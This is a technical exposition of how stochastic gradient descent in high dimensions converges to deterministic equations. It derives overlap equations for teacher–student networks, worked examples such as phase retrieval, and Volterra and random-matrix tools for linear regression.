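# Predicting gradient descent in high dimensions: deterministic limits and their finite-size errors

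## Background: why training curves become predictable in high dimension

Gradient descent is the standard method for fitting a machine-learning model to data. The model has adjustable numbers called weights, and a loss function measures how far its output is from the right answer on a given example. The training loss is the average loss over the n examples in the data set. The test loss, also called the population risk or generalisation error, is the average over new examples from the same source, and it is the loss that ultimately matters. Each step of gradient descent moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) saves computation by using a single example or a small batch at each step instead of the whole data set.

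SGD starts from random weights and chooses examples at random, so two runs take different paths. Their loss curves differ visibly when there are few weights but nearly coincide when there are many weights and the data is random. As the dimension grows, the curves approach the solution of a deterministic equation. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare limits of this kind to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles but which still works for a real parcel of gas.

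Calculating a test loss requires knowing where the labels come from, and for photographs or text nobody does. Theorists therefore use a teacher–student set-up: one model, the teacher, has fixed weights and produces the labels, and a second model, the student, trains on them. In the simplest case both are linear. The input x has d independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1, the teacher is a vector w⋆ of length 1, and the label is y = w⋆·x plus noise of variance σ². SGD on the squared loss ½(w·x − y)² then changes the student's weights by the rule

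w ← w − (γ/d)(w·x − y)x,

where γ/d is the step size. On a new input the student misses the teacher's output by (w − w⋆)·x. Because the coordinates of x are independent with variance 1, the test loss is

½‖w − w⋆‖² + ½σ² = ½(q − 2m + 1) + ½σ²,

with q = ‖w‖² and m = w·w⋆. Two numbers determine the test loss, however large d is. Numbers of this sort are summary statistics, or order parameters in the language of physics. Small nonlinear networks allow the same reduction when the inputs are Gaussian. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer, where the first-layer weights enter the test loss only through overlaps: inner products of the student units' weight vectors with one another and with the teacher's. A student and a teacher with four hidden units each, on 784 inputs, have 3,136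 student weights in the first layer and only 26 overlaps that change during training.

### Concentration

Summary statistics vary little between runs because each one is a sum over d coordinates. For example, if the starting weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1/d, each squared weight has mean 1/d and variance 2/d², since the fourth moment of a mean-zero Gaussian is three times its squared variance. The squared length of the weight vector is the sum of these d terms, so it has mean 1 and variance 2/d. Its standard deviation is therefore √(2/d), which is 0.14 at d = 100 and 0.014 at d = 10,000. Increasing d does not make an individual weight more predictable relative to its typical size.

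The argument does not require full independence. If every pair of squared coordinates has correlation ρ, the variance of the sum becomes (2/d)(1 + (d − 1)ρ). This is still of order 1/d when ρ is of order 1/d, but if ρ stays at 0.1 as d grows, the standard deviation levels off near 0.45. "Weakly dependent" therefore has to mean that the average correlation shrinks about as fast as 1/d. *Thin-shell bounds via parallel coupling* (2025) proves that this holds for all isotropic log-concave vectors, so the length of such a vector fluctuates by about 1/√d of its average, as it would with independent coordinates. The class includes a uniformly random point in any convex body, after rescaling to uncorrelated coordinates of unit variance.

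Probabilists call this shrinking of random variation "concentration", and physicists call it "self-averaging". It also occurs in quantities that are not simple sums, such as the eigenvalues of a large random matrix. In *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2026) compare the eigenvalues of one random symmetric matrix with 8,000 rows with the semicircle curve that theory gives for infinite size. The two agree without averaging over matrices.

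A similar count shows why q and m stay predictable during training, despite thousands of random updates, when every step uses a new example. Each step changes q or m by an amount of order 1/d. Part of this change is determined by the current values of q and m, and the rest depends on which example is drawn. After k steps, the rescaled time is t = k/d. Over td steps, the predictable parts add up to order t. The random parts average to zero given everything that came before, so they mostly cancel, leaving a total of order √(td)/d = √(t/d). At t = 1 and d = 10,000, this is about 0.01.

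Reents and Urbanczik (1998), in *Self-averaging and On-line Learning*, turned the counting argument into a proof. In the present notation (they write N for d and μ for k), they bounded the variance by a term of order 1/d plus terms for any mismatch in the starting values and the average increments, all multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially in t. The bound is useful at moderate t but soon becomes too loose as t grows, although the actual error can be far smaller than such a bound. Goldt and colleagues plotted one run of SGD at d = 784 against the deterministic prediction, and the two agreed very closely.

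Concentration can fail, as in an example from Reents and Urbanczik. The student is a perceptron, which outputs the sign of w·x and starts from w = 0. Each input is equally likely to be Gaussian or a multiple of the teacher's weight vector. If a multiple comes first, the first update points the student exactly along the teacher, leaving nothing to learn. If a Gaussian input comes first, the student improves gradually, and the multiples never change it. The random type of the first input therefore determines the whole curve, at every d.

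The example is contrived, as its inventors admit. *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2022) gives a more natural one, in which a two-layer network classifies four Gaussian clusters at the corners of a square, with opposite corners sharing a label. The equations are deterministic, but the random starting weights can still determine which solution the network follows. With Gaussian starting weights, it moves toward a poor classifier with probability 29/32. Raising the dimension does not remove this risk, but widening the network does.

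### Three ways to take a limit

The oldest theory of SGD holds the dimension fixed and lets the step size ε go to zero. The path of the weights then converges to gradient flow on the test loss, the smooth curve that always follows the direction of steepest descent. Covering a given stretch of that curve takes a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, so if every step needs a new example, the number of examples grows without bound as ε goes to zero. Ben Arous and colleagues give this as the reason for a different theory in high dimension, where arbitrarily small steps would require too much data.

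That theory rests on the proportional limit, in which d and the number of examples n go to infinity together with n/d fixed. The step size is γ/d, which is large enough for gradient noise to affect the limit. To see why, let e be the student's error on the current example. The input has squared length close to d, so an update with step size ε has squared length about ε²e²d. Over the 1/ε steps that make up one unit of progress, these squared lengths add up to about εde². If ε is much smaller than 1/d, the sum vanishes and gradient flow is the right description. If ε = γ/d, the sum is about γe², and gradient noise adds a term to the limiting equations. Ben Arous and colleagues call this step-size scaling critical. Reents and Urbanczik had already warned, for the same reason, that taking d to infinity is more than taking a small step.

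A third limit takes the number p of hidden units to infinity, while d may stay fixed. Simon and colleagues describe two outcomes, depending on how the output is scaled. If the last layer shrinks like 1/√p, each weight moves so little that the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features, which is called the "lazy" regime. If it shrinks like 1/p, the weights move substantially, and the theory describes the distribution of hidden units rather than individual units. That distribution obeys a partial differential equation over a space with about d dimensions, so getting numbers from it is hard when d is large.

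*From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs* (Arnaboldi, Stephan and colleagues, 2023) showed that a deterministic description of two-layer networks holds whenever γ/(dp) goes to zero. This covers all three limits, in which the step size γ shrinks, the input dimension d grows or the network width p grows. The equations differ between these cases because the noise term has a factor of γ/p, so it remains when d grows with γ and p fixed and vanishes in the other two. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) studies a case between the limits, where the size of the hidden layers grows along with the input dimension and the step size is small enough for the gradient noise to vanish.

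### New examples or reused ones

In one-pass SGD, also called online SGD, every step uses a new example, so the number of examples equals the number of steps and n/d is the final value of t. Multi-pass training reuses a fixed data set, so n/d stays fixed while t keeps growing. For instance, with n = 2d and one example per step, each example has been used twice on average by t = 4.

The linear student illustrates the effect of reusing an example. Suppose the student's error on an example (x, y) is e. After one update on that example, the error on it is e(1 − γ‖x‖²/d), which is very nearly (1 − γ)e because ‖x‖²/d concentrates near 1. At γ = 1 the update removes nearly all of the error, including the part due to label noise. For an unrelated input x′, the same update shifts the output by (γ/d)e(x·x′). Because x·x′ is of order √d, this shift is only about γe/√d, or one percent of e at γ = 1 and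 d = 10,000. The update therefore has a large effect on the error when the example is reused, but hardly any effect on test error measured on other inputs.

In one-pass training, the imprint an example leaves on the weights doesn't complicate the analysis, because the example is never reused. The weights are always independent of the next input, so each gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the test loss. *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks* (Veiga, Stephan and colleagues, 2022) describes this as working directly on the population risk. Given the weights, w·x is Gaussian with variance q, and q and m are enough to predict the average effect of the next step.

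This simple description fails when training reuses examples. The student's error on a repeated example depends on the earlier visit and all the updates since. The output w·x on a training input no longer follows the Gaussian law that holds for a new one, and training loss falls below test loss. The current values of q and m no longer determine what happens next, so the theory must also track the past. For linear models it does this with a Volterra equation, in which the present loss depends on all earlier losses. For nonlinear models, dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) uses functions of two times. This added complexity is hard to avoid when studying overfitting, because one-pass theory cannot capture the effect, as *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* (Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2026) points out.

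### A short history

Reents and Urbanczik trace online learning to Shun-ichi Amari in 1967 and to Kinzel and Ruján in 1990. In the mid-1990s Biehl, Schwarze, Saad, Solla and Riegler, working in statistical physics, used heuristic arguments to derive closed equations for the overlaps in two-layer networks. Reents and Urbanczik gave conditions for a proof in 1998, and in 2019 Goldt and colleagues proved the two-layer equations correct for smooth, bounded activation functions, with an error of order 1/√d. The 2022 theorem of Ben Arous and colleagues covers a general family of one-pass problems and any set of summary statistics whose equations close. Gheissari and Jagannath (2025), in *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent*, extended many of these limits to non-Gaussian data. The theory of reused data developed separately from DMFT, which physicists introduced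 in the early 1980s to study disordered magnets called spin glasses. Mignacco and colleagues applied it to SGD with very large batches in 2020, Celentano and colleagues made it rigorous for gradient flow in 2021, and Paquette and colleagues treated small batches in linear regression from 2021 on. Nonlinear models with small batches remained unsolved until early 2026, when Fan and Wang, in *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models*, solved the case for SGD itself and Nishiyama and Imaizumi independently solved it for a continuous-time approximation to SGD.

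### The order of work

To predict a training curve, we first choose how the quantities involved scale with one another, because a single run is consistent with more than one scaling. For example, the network that Goldt and colleagues simulated had 784 inputs and, in the present notation, γ = 0.2. It belongs both to a sequence of ever larger networks with γ fixed and to a sequence of ever smaller steps at d = 784, and the two sequences lead to different equations. After choosing the scaling, we derive the equations for the summary statistics and solve them, usually by computer. We then run simulations at several values of d, holding γ, n/d and the range of t fixed so that the curves can lie on one plot, and try to explain any remaining differences. A spread between runs that halves when d quadruples is ordinary concentration. If the gap between the average curve and the solution stays the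 same when d quadruples, there must be another explanation, such as a step size outside the assumed scaling or data that violate the assumptions.

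## Deriving the equations when every example is new

In one-pass training, the next example is independent of the current weights, so the average effect of a step is an ordinary average over the data. We always start with the exact change that one step makes to a summary statistic, average it over the new example, and then let d go to infinity. Linear regression is a good first case because its averaged equation is exact at every d.

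### Linear regression

Return to the linear student and teacher, and write ε for the label noise. Let v = w − w⋆ be the student's weight error and r = ‖v‖² its squared length, so that the test loss is ½r + ½σ². The student's error on the new example is then v·x − ε, and one step of size γ/d replaces v with v − (γ/d)(v·x − ε)x. Squaring gives

r_new = r − (2γ/d)(v·x − ε)(v·x) + (γ²/d²)(v·x − ε)²‖x‖².

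In the middle term, (v·x)² has mean r and the noise averages to zero, which leaves −2γr/d. In the last term, the noise contributes σ² times the mean of ‖x‖², or dσ². The remaining piece is the mean of (v·x)²‖x‖². To find it, choose coordinates in which v lies along the first axis, so that (v·x)² = r x₁². The product x₁²·x₁² has mean 3, and each of the other d − 1 products x₁²xⱼ² has mean 1. The total is (d + 2)r, and therefore

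E[r_new] = (1 − 2γ/d + γ²(d + 2)/d²) r + γ²σ²/d.

The right-hand side is linear in r, so the same recursion governs the average of r over all runs, without any approximation.

A step takes 1/d units of the rescaled time t. Subtracting r and multiplying by d gives the average rate of change, −(2γ − γ²)r + γ²σ² + 2γ²r/d. As d goes to infinity the last term vanishes, and the limit is

dr/dt = −(2γ − γ²)r + γ²σ².

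This equation relies on three approximations. The first drops the term 2γ²r/d, which reflects a slight correlation between the student's error and the length of the input. The second replaces discrete steps with a derivative, which turns (1 − c/d)^(td) into e^(−ct), with c = 2γ − γ², and also introduces an error of order 1/d. The third replaces a single run with the average, which ignores fluctuations of order 1/√d, larger than both other errors. If the step size shrank faster than 1/d, the two terms in γ² would also disappear, leaving gradient flow.

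Under gradient flow, which lacks those two terms, r always decays to zero, and faster for larger γ. With them, decay is fastest at γ = 1 and stops at γ = 2, beyond which r grows. For γ below 2, r settles at γσ²/(2 − γ). At γ = 1 this limit is σ², which gives a final test loss of σ², twice the ½σ² of a perfect student.

In *Hitting the High-Dimensional Notes*, Collins-Woodfin, Paquette and colleagues (2023) proved a deterministic limit for a broad class of models, including logistic regression, with Gaussian inputs whose covariance matrix can be anything with a bounded largest eigenvalue. Because gradient noise adds up over all d directions, the ceiling on γ should depend on the average eigenvalue of the covariance, not the largest. Their simulations of logistic regression at d = 1,000 support this: when they held the average at 1 and varied the largest eigenvalue from about 2.2 to 8.5, SGD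 stopped approaching the teacher at γ ≈ 12 in every case.

### Two-layer networks

David Saad and Sara Solla applied the same method to networks with a hidden layer in 1995. Barber, Saad and Sollich (1996), in *Finite-size effects in on-line learning of multilayer neural networks*, give the equations in compact form; their N, η and α are d, γ and t here. The student has p hidden units with weight vectors w₁, …, w_p, and the teacher has M units with fixed weight vectors w⋆₁, …, w⋆_M. Each network adds up its hidden units' outputs, which makes it a "soft committee machine". On an input x the student's units receive aᵢ = wᵢ·x and the teacher's receive bₙ = w⋆ₙ·x. The activation function g turns these into outputs, so the student's error is

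e = Σᵢ g(aᵢ) − Σₙ g(bₙ) − ε.

The overlaps are Rᵢₙ = wᵢ·w⋆ₙ between student and teacher, Qᵢⱼ = wᵢ·wⱼ within the student, and Tₙₘ = w⋆ₙ·w⋆ₘ within the teacher. The test loss ½E[e²] depends on the input only through the aᵢ and bₙ. For a Gaussian input that is independent of the weights, these p + M numbers are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariances Q, R and T, so the overlaps determine the test loss. For the usual choice g(x) = erf(x/√2), a smooth step from −1 to 1, the loss has an explicit formula. For two of these Gaussian variables u and u′, with variances C and C′ and covariance D, the mean of g(u)g(u′) is (2/π) arcsin(D/√((1 + C)(1 + C′))). Adding such terms over all pairs, with the appropriate signs, gives the loss.

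SGD replaces wᵢ with wᵢ − (γ/d)g′(aᵢ)e x. Taking inner products with w⋆ₙ and with the updated wⱼ gives the changes in the overlaps:

ΔRᵢₙ = −(γ/d) g′(aᵢ) e bₙ,

ΔQᵢⱼ = −(γ/d)[g′(aᵢ)aⱼ + g′(aⱼ)aᵢ] e + (γ²/d²) g′(aᵢ)g′(aⱼ) e²‖x‖².

The term in γ² appears only in Q, because there both vectors in the inner product move and their movements multiply. The teacher does not move, so R has no such term. The factor ‖x‖² is close to d, which cancels one of the two powers of d and makes the squared term as large as the others. Averaging over the input and letting d go to infinity gives

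dRᵢₙ/dt = −γ E[g′(aᵢ) e bₙ],

dQᵢⱼ/dt = −γ E[(g′(aᵢ)aⱼ + g′(aⱼ)aᵢ) e] + γ² E[g′(aᵢ)g′(aⱼ) e²].

Label noise averages out of every term except the last, where it adds γ²σ²E[g′(aᵢ)g′(aⱼ)]. If the student and teacher each have one unit, g(x) = x, and the teacher's weight vector has length 1, then the squared weight error is r = Q − 2R + 1, and combining the equations for Q and R recovers the regression equation.

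For the system to be useful, the averages must depend only on the overlaps, and they do, again because the aᵢ and bₙ are Gaussian. Expanding e splits each average in the γ terms into integrals over at most three Gaussian variables. *Align, then memorise* (2020) notes that these integrals have closed forms for erf and linear units. The γ² term involves integrals over four variables, which also have closed forms for erf. For other activation functions, one can evaluate the integrals numerically.

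*Generalisation dynamics of online learning in over-parameterised neural networks* (2019) derives the equations by assuming that the input dimension is large and that there is enough data for training to visit each example only once. A proof for nonlinear networks must also show, for example, that the student's own lengths Qᵢᵢ stay bounded, because no estimate of the error would hold if they grew without bound. *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks* supplied this step, which was missing from the 2019 proof by Goldt and colleagues. Its own theorem requires the right-hand side of the equations to change at a bounded rate as the overlaps vary. Erf units meet this requirement, but ReLU units, which output max(0, x), violate it when two weight vectors become parallel, so they need an extra condition.

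In typical solutions, the loss falls quickly to a plateau on which every student unit has about the same overlap with every teacher unit. The network then behaves almost like a linear one. Later the student units specialise, each aligning with a particular teacher unit, and the loss falls again. If the student units start exactly alike, they stay alike under the equations, so the time spent on the plateau depends on small initial differences.

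### The general theorem

Ben Arous and colleagues found conditions under which the same steps work for any loss. Let Φ(w) be the test loss and δ the step size. The gradient on a single example is ∇Φ plus a random remainder with mean zero and covariance matrix V(w). The summary statistics are a fixed number of smooth functions of the weights, u = (u₁, …, u_ℓ), and J is the matrix of their first derivatives. A Taylor expansion of one step shows that, per unit of δ, the average change in uᵢ is approximately

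−∇Φ·∇uᵢ + (δ/2) Tr(V∇²uᵢ),

and the covariance of the changes is approximately δJVJᵀ. Here ∇²uᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives and Tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The first part of the average is the gradient-flow drift, and the second is the contribution of gradient noise.

Both expressions still depend on the full weight vector. The statistics close if, as the dimension grows, the first expression approaches a function h(u) and the second a function Σ(u), uniformly over all weights whose statistics lie in a given bounded region. Two weight vectors with the same statistics then have the same future, as far as the statistics are concerned. Under this condition and some bounds on size, the theorem states that u converges to the solution of

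du = h(u) ds + √Σ(u) dB,

where B is Brownian motion and s = kδ. For δ = γ/d this clock is s = γt.

We can apply the theorem to the regression example with u = r. Here ∇Φ = v, ∇r = 2v and ∇²r is twice the identity. The moments computed earlier give Tr V = (d + 1)r + dσ², so the average change tends to h(r) = −2r + γ(r + σ²). Multiplying by γ to convert from s to t gives the equation for dr/dt found above. For the random part, δJVJᵀ = (4γ/d)(2r² + σ²r), which vanishes as d grows, so Σ = 0 and the limit is an ordinary differential equation.

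The bounds on size allow statistics that are linear in the weights, such as the overlap with a teacher, as well as squared lengths. In general, a statistic's second derivatives must be at most of order 1/√δ, and its third derivatives must be bounded. The gradient noise must have length at most of order 1/√δ and must not line up too strongly with the gradients of the statistics. In regression the noise has length of order √d, so the step size δ can be at most of order 1/d. These conditions need to hold only where the statistics are bounded, so the loss need not be well behaved everywhere.

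To find a set of statistics that closes, one usually starts with the quantity of interest, calculates its average change, and adds the new quantities on the right-hand side until no new ones appear. Ben Arous and colleagues needed seven statistics for a small network separating two Gaussian clusters, and 22 for the problem with four clusters at the corners of a square. Gheissari and Jagannath describe a wide class of problems that need no such search. If the data are Gaussian and enter the loss only through a fixed number of projections, the inner products of the weight vectors with one another and with the true vectors are enough.

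Sometimes the procedure never ends. Suppose the inputs in linear regression have covariance K instead of the identity. The average change in ‖v‖² then involves v·Kv, whose change involves v·K²v, and so on through every power of K. For general K, no fixed number of these statistics gives a closed system of equations. Collins-Woodfin and colleagues use one equation for each eigenvector of K, for a total of d.

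The random term √Σ dB drops out for the natural statistics in all the examples that Ben Arous and colleagues work out, but it returns when they magnify the neighbourhood of a fixed point. In one example, each observation is a d × d matrix λw⋆w⋆ᵀ plus independent Gaussian noise in every entry, and the student fits a matrix of the form wwᵀ. From a random start the overlap m = w·w⋆ is of order 1/√d. In the limit this is zero, where the differential equation has a fixed point and predicts no learning. The magnified statistic z = √d·m does move. With step size 1/d, and once the length of w has settled at 1, it follows

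dz = 4(λ − 1)z ds + 2√2 dB.

For λ < 1 the drift pulls z back to zero, and for λ > 1 it drives z away from zero, so the student can find the signal. The value λ = 1 is also the known statistical threshold for estimating w⋆ in this problem.

### Phase retrieval with one neuron

In phase retrieval the aim is to recover a vector from the squares of its projections, a problem that arises in X-ray crystallography and astronomical imaging. Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues (2024), in *Escaping mediocrity*, reduce it to a single equation that is simple enough to solve by hand. The teacher produces y = (w⋆·x)² plus noise of variance Δ, which plays the role of σ², and the student computes (w·x)². Both vectors have length 1, and after every step the student divides w by its length to keep it so. (The paper gives inputs variance 1/d and weights length √d, which leads to the same γ.)

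Write a = w·x and b = w⋆·x. Each has variance 1, and their covariance is m. The student's error is e = a² − b² minus the noise, and the gradient of ½e² is 2e a x. Before the division by length, a step makes the following changes:

Δm = −(2γ/d) e ab,

Δq = −(4γ/d) e a² + (4γ²/d²) e²a²‖x‖²,

where q = ‖w‖² was 1 before the step. Dividing w by its new length multiplies m by about 1 − ½Δq, so the overall change in m is close to Δm − ½mΔq.

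Three Gaussian averages are needed. The first is E[e ab] = E[a³b] − E[ab³] = 3m − 3m = 0, so on average the raw step does not change the overlap at all. The second is E[e a²] = 3 − (1 + 2m²) = 2(1 − m²). The third is E[e²a²] = 15 − 2(3 + 12m²) + (3 + 12m²) + Δ = 12(1 − m²) + Δ. Substituting these, with s = γt, gives

dm/ds = m[4(1 − 6γ)(1 − m²) − 2γΔ].

All the learning therefore comes from the change in the length of w. The average gradient shortens w without reducing its component along the teacher, so restoring the length raises m. Gradient noise lengthens w, so restoring the length lowers m.

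The test loss is 2(1 − m²) + ½Δ, so the excess over the noise floor is 2(1 − m²). One fixed point of the equation is m = 0, where the student knows nothing about the teacher and the excess loss is 2. The others satisfy

m² = 1 − γΔ/(2(1 − 6γ)).

They come as a pair, because w and −w give the same output. The excess loss at either one is γΔ/(1 − 6γ). For Δ = 1, this is 0.07 at γ = 0.05 and 0.25 at γ = 0.1.

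Without label noise, m grows from a small non-zero value only if γ < 1/6. With noise, the limit falls to γ < 2/(12 + Δ), or about 0.154 for Δ = 1, because m² must also be positive in the formula above. At this lower limit, the residual excess loss reaches 2 and the informative fixed points merge with m = 0. Below the limit, m = 0 is unstable, but a random start lies within about 1/√d of m = 0, so the time needed to escape grows with d.

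In simulations of *Escaping mediocrity* at d = 3,000, the average over runs followed the solution well. The constraint on length is not what creates the ceiling, either. Rangriz (2025), in *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks*, studied the same problem with the length free to change. While m is zero, the squared length q then obeys, in the present notation,

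dq/dt = 4γq[1 − 3q + γ(15q² − 6q + 3 + Δ)].

For small γ, the length q settles at a stable fixed point close to 1/3 if it starts below a second, unstable fixed point, and diverges if it starts above it. With no noise, the unstable point falls to q = 1 exactly when γ = 1/6, so a student that starts at length 1 diverges for any larger γ. Above γ ≈ 0.18, the two fixed points have merged and disappeared, and q diverges from every starting length.

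### From narrow networks to wide ones

The equations for two-layer networks assumed a fixed number of hidden units p. Mean-field theory, which describes the distribution of hidden units in a very wide network, seems to belong to a different subject. The connection is easiest to see if the network averages its hidden units' outputs instead of adding them. Each unit's gradient then carries a factor 1/p. A step changes the overlaps by terms of order γ/(pd), plus a squared term of order γ²/(p²d). On the clock s = γt/p, which is the earlier s when p = 1, the equations take the form

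dR/ds = A(Q, R), dQ/ds = B(Q, R) + (γ/p) C(Q, R),

where A and B are the averages in the gradient-flow terms and C is the average in the squared term. In their unified treatment, Arnaboldi and colleagues bound the error in the overlaps by e^(cs)√(γ/(pd)) for a constant c, provided γ/p stays bounded.

Suppose now that γ and p both vary with d, so that γ/p is proportional to d^(−a). The phase diagram paper distinguishes four cases:

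| Exponent a | Terms that survive | Steps needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a > 0 | gradient flow only | order d^(1+a) | label noise leaves no residual excess loss |
| a = 0 | both | order d | label noise leaves a residual excess loss |
| −½ < a < 0 | squared term only | order d^(1+2a) | overlaps with the teacher stay at their starting values |
| a < −½ | unknown | – | no proof of a deterministic limit |

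Removing the noise term, as in the first row, takes more examples. The paper tested the prediction at fixed width, where the residual excess loss should fall in proportion to γ. With γ proportional to d^(−1/2), the fitted exponents of d were between −0.46 and −0.50. With γ proportional to d^(−1/4), the fits were rougher, with exponents between −0.20 and −0.30.

Mean-field theory belongs in the first row, because γ/p goes to zero when p grows with γ fixed. The noise term remains in a wide network only if γ grows in proportion to p. Without the noise term, the overlap equations and the mean-field equation describe the same motion in different variables.

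Both sets of variables are inconvenient at large width. The number of overlaps grows like p²/2, so they outnumber the weights once p is of the order of d. Afanah and Rosenow (2025) met the same difficulty in an equilibrium version of the problem, in *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine*. The mean-field density is defined over about d dimensions. Arnaboldi and colleagues reduced the number of variables by splitting each student vector into its projection on the teacher's M directions and a remainder orthogonal to them. For each student vector, they keep the M overlaps with the teacher and the squared length of the remainder, and they treat the remainders' directions as independent and uniformly random. With M = 4 and p = 1,000, this reduces 504,500 overlaps to 5,000 numbers. In the limit of infinite width, the density needs only M + 1 dimensions, whatever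 d is.

The proof requires starting weights drawn independently from a distribution with no preferred direction. The error in the test loss is then of order 1/√p, up to a logarithmic factor, with a prefactor that grows exponentially with training time. If d is also large, the remainders are nearly orthogonal to one another, and ignoring their inner products adds an error of order 1/√d. The remainders may not stay independent, but the approximation still works because the other units affect each unit only through their average.

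Phase retrieval shows the effect of width on the ceiling. *Escaping mediocrity* extends the calculation to a student that averages p squared units, each of length 1. Near a random start, every unit's overlap with the teacher grows at the rate

4[1 − (γ/p)(1 + 1/p + 4/p² + Δ/2)]

on the clock s. For p = 1 and no label noise this changes sign at γ = 1/6, as before. For p = 10 it changes sign at γ ≈ 8.8, and for very wide networks at γ = p. If γ stays fixed while p grows, the rate approaches 4, its value under gradient flow.

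## Linear models with many directions: random matrices and the Volterra equation

Real inputs vary more in some directions than in others, so their covariance matrix K has many different eigenvalues. As the previous section showed, predicting v·Kv, where v is the weight error, then requires v·K²v, which requires v·K³v, and so on. If K has only a few distinct eigenvalues, it is enough to track the squared length of v within each eigenspace. Otherwise, the resolvent of K can combine all the statistics into a single function, which can often be calculated using random-matrix theory.

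In this section the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance K, and r is the excess risk v·Kv. The test loss is still ½r + ½σ², and when K = I, r equals ‖v‖², its earlier definition.

### One function in place of many overlaps

The resolvent of K is the matrix (K + z)⁻¹, where z is a number that we can vary. Consider the statistic

G(z) = v·(K + z)⁻¹v.

Expanding it in powers of 1/z gives ‖v‖²/z − v·Kv/z² + v·K²v/z³ and so on, so the single function G contains every statistic on the endless list. In the limit of large d, its average rate of change under one-pass SGD is

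dG/dt = −2γ v·K(K + z)⁻¹v + (γ²/d) Tr[K(K + z)⁻¹] (r + σ²).

Since K(K + z)⁻¹ = I − z(K + z)⁻¹, the first term equals −2γ(‖v‖² − zG(z)). The behaviour of G at large z gives both ‖v‖² and r, so the equations for G close without a new statistic.

Collins-Woodfin and Paquette (2023) base a proof on this closure in *High-dimensional limit of one-pass SGD on least squares*. They take z on a circle in the complex plane that encloses all the eigenvalues, and recover statistics such as ‖v‖² by averaging over the circle. For any quadratic statistic, they bound the gap between SGD and its deterministic limit by slightly more than order 1/√d, times a factor that grows exponentially with t. The inputs need not be Gaussian, as long as their quadratic forms concentrate well enough.

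### The Volterra equation for one-pass SGD

For the loss curve itself there is a shorter route. Let Σ be the average of the matrix vvᵀ over runs, so that the average excess risk is Tr(KΣ). Applying one SGD step to v and averaging the new vvᵀ over a Gaussian input gives an exact recursion:

Σ_new = Σ − (γ/d)(KΣ + ΣK) + (γ²/d²)[(r + σ²)K + 2KΣK].

The last term, 2KΣK, is usually much smaller than the others, and the theory drops it. Replacing steps with a derivative then gives

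dΣ/dt = −γ(KΣ + ΣK) + (γ²/d)(r + σ²)K.

This is a linear equation with a source. Its solution is the decayed initial matrix plus all the noise added since the start, each contribution having decayed for the time elapsed since it arrived. Multiplying by K and taking the trace gives

r(t) = Tr(KΣ₀e^(−2γKt)) + γ² ∫₀ᵗ (1/d) Tr(K²e^(−2γK(t−s))) (r(s) + σ²) ds,

where Σ₀ is the initial value of Σ. This is the Volterra equation for one-pass SGD.

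The first term is the excess risk under gradient flow on the test loss, where the error in a direction with eigenvalue λ decays at rate γλ. The second term is the excess risk added by gradient noise. At time s the noise is proportional to the current loss, r(s) + σ², and it enters each direction in proportion to λ. A second factor of λ appears because an error in that direction adds λ times its square to the excess risk. The exponential describes how SGD later removes the error caused by the noise.

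If K = I, the kernel (the factor multiplying r(s) + σ²) is γ²e^(−2γ(t−s)). Differentiating the Volterra equation then gives dr/dt = −2γr + γ²(r + σ²), the isotropic equation from the previous section.

With unequal eigenvalues the directions affect one another, although K does not mix them. Suppose half the eigenvalues are 1.9 and half are 0.1, with γ = 1, no label noise, and an initial error spread evenly over all directions with r(0) = 1. The solution is

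r(t) = 0.895e^(−2t) + 0.105e^(−0.19t).

Gradient flow would instead give 0.95e^(−3.8t) + 0.05e^(−0.2t). At t = 10, the excess risk is 0.016 under SGD and 0.007 under gradient flow. Exactly half of SGD's excess risk then lies in the directions with eigenvalue 1.9, where gradient flow leaves almost none. The remaining errors in the slow directions produce gradient noise, which keeps disturbing the fast ones.

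A standard way to solve a Volterra equation is to start with the gradient-flow term and apply the kernel repeatedly. *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?* describes the resulting series. The second term of the series is the risk from noise generated by the gradient-flow error, the third is the risk from noise generated by that noise, and so on. When the kernel's total area is less than 1, the series converges and the loss stays bounded.

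### The spectrum of a finite data set

When training reuses n fixed examples, the sample covariance K̂ = (1/n)XᵀX takes the place of K in the dynamics. Here X is the n × d matrix whose rows are the inputs. Even if K = I, the eigenvalues of K̂ differ from one another, because n examples cover some directions better than others by chance. To find their distribution we need only the average of the resolvent's diagonal entries,

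φ(z) = (1/d) Tr (K̂ + z)⁻¹.

Write R for (K̂ + z)⁻¹. Since (K̂ + z)R is the identity, taking its trace and dividing by d gives

1 = zφ + (1/d) × (the sum over all examples of xᵢ·Rxᵢ/n).

R depends on xᵢ, so we cannot average over xᵢ with R held fixed. We can, however, take example i out of the data set. If R₋ᵢ is the resolvent without it, a standard formula for changing a matrix by one outer product gives xᵢ·Rxᵢ/n = a/(1 + a), with a = xᵢ·R₋ᵢxᵢ/n. Now xᵢ is independent of R₋ᵢ, so a concentrates near Tr(R₋ᵢ)/n. Removing one example barely changes the trace, and a is therefore close to cφ, where c = d/n. Every term in the sum has the same limit, and

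1 = zφ + φ/(1 + cφ).

This is the Marchenko–Pastur equation, named after the mathematicians who found the limiting spectrum in 1967. It is quadratic in φ. Evaluating the solution just beside z = −λ in the complex plane gives the density of eigenvalues at λ:

ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πcλ), with λ± = (1 ± √c)².

If there are fewer examples than dimensions, a further fraction 1 − n/d of the eigenvalues are exactly zero, because the data contain no information about the corresponding directions.

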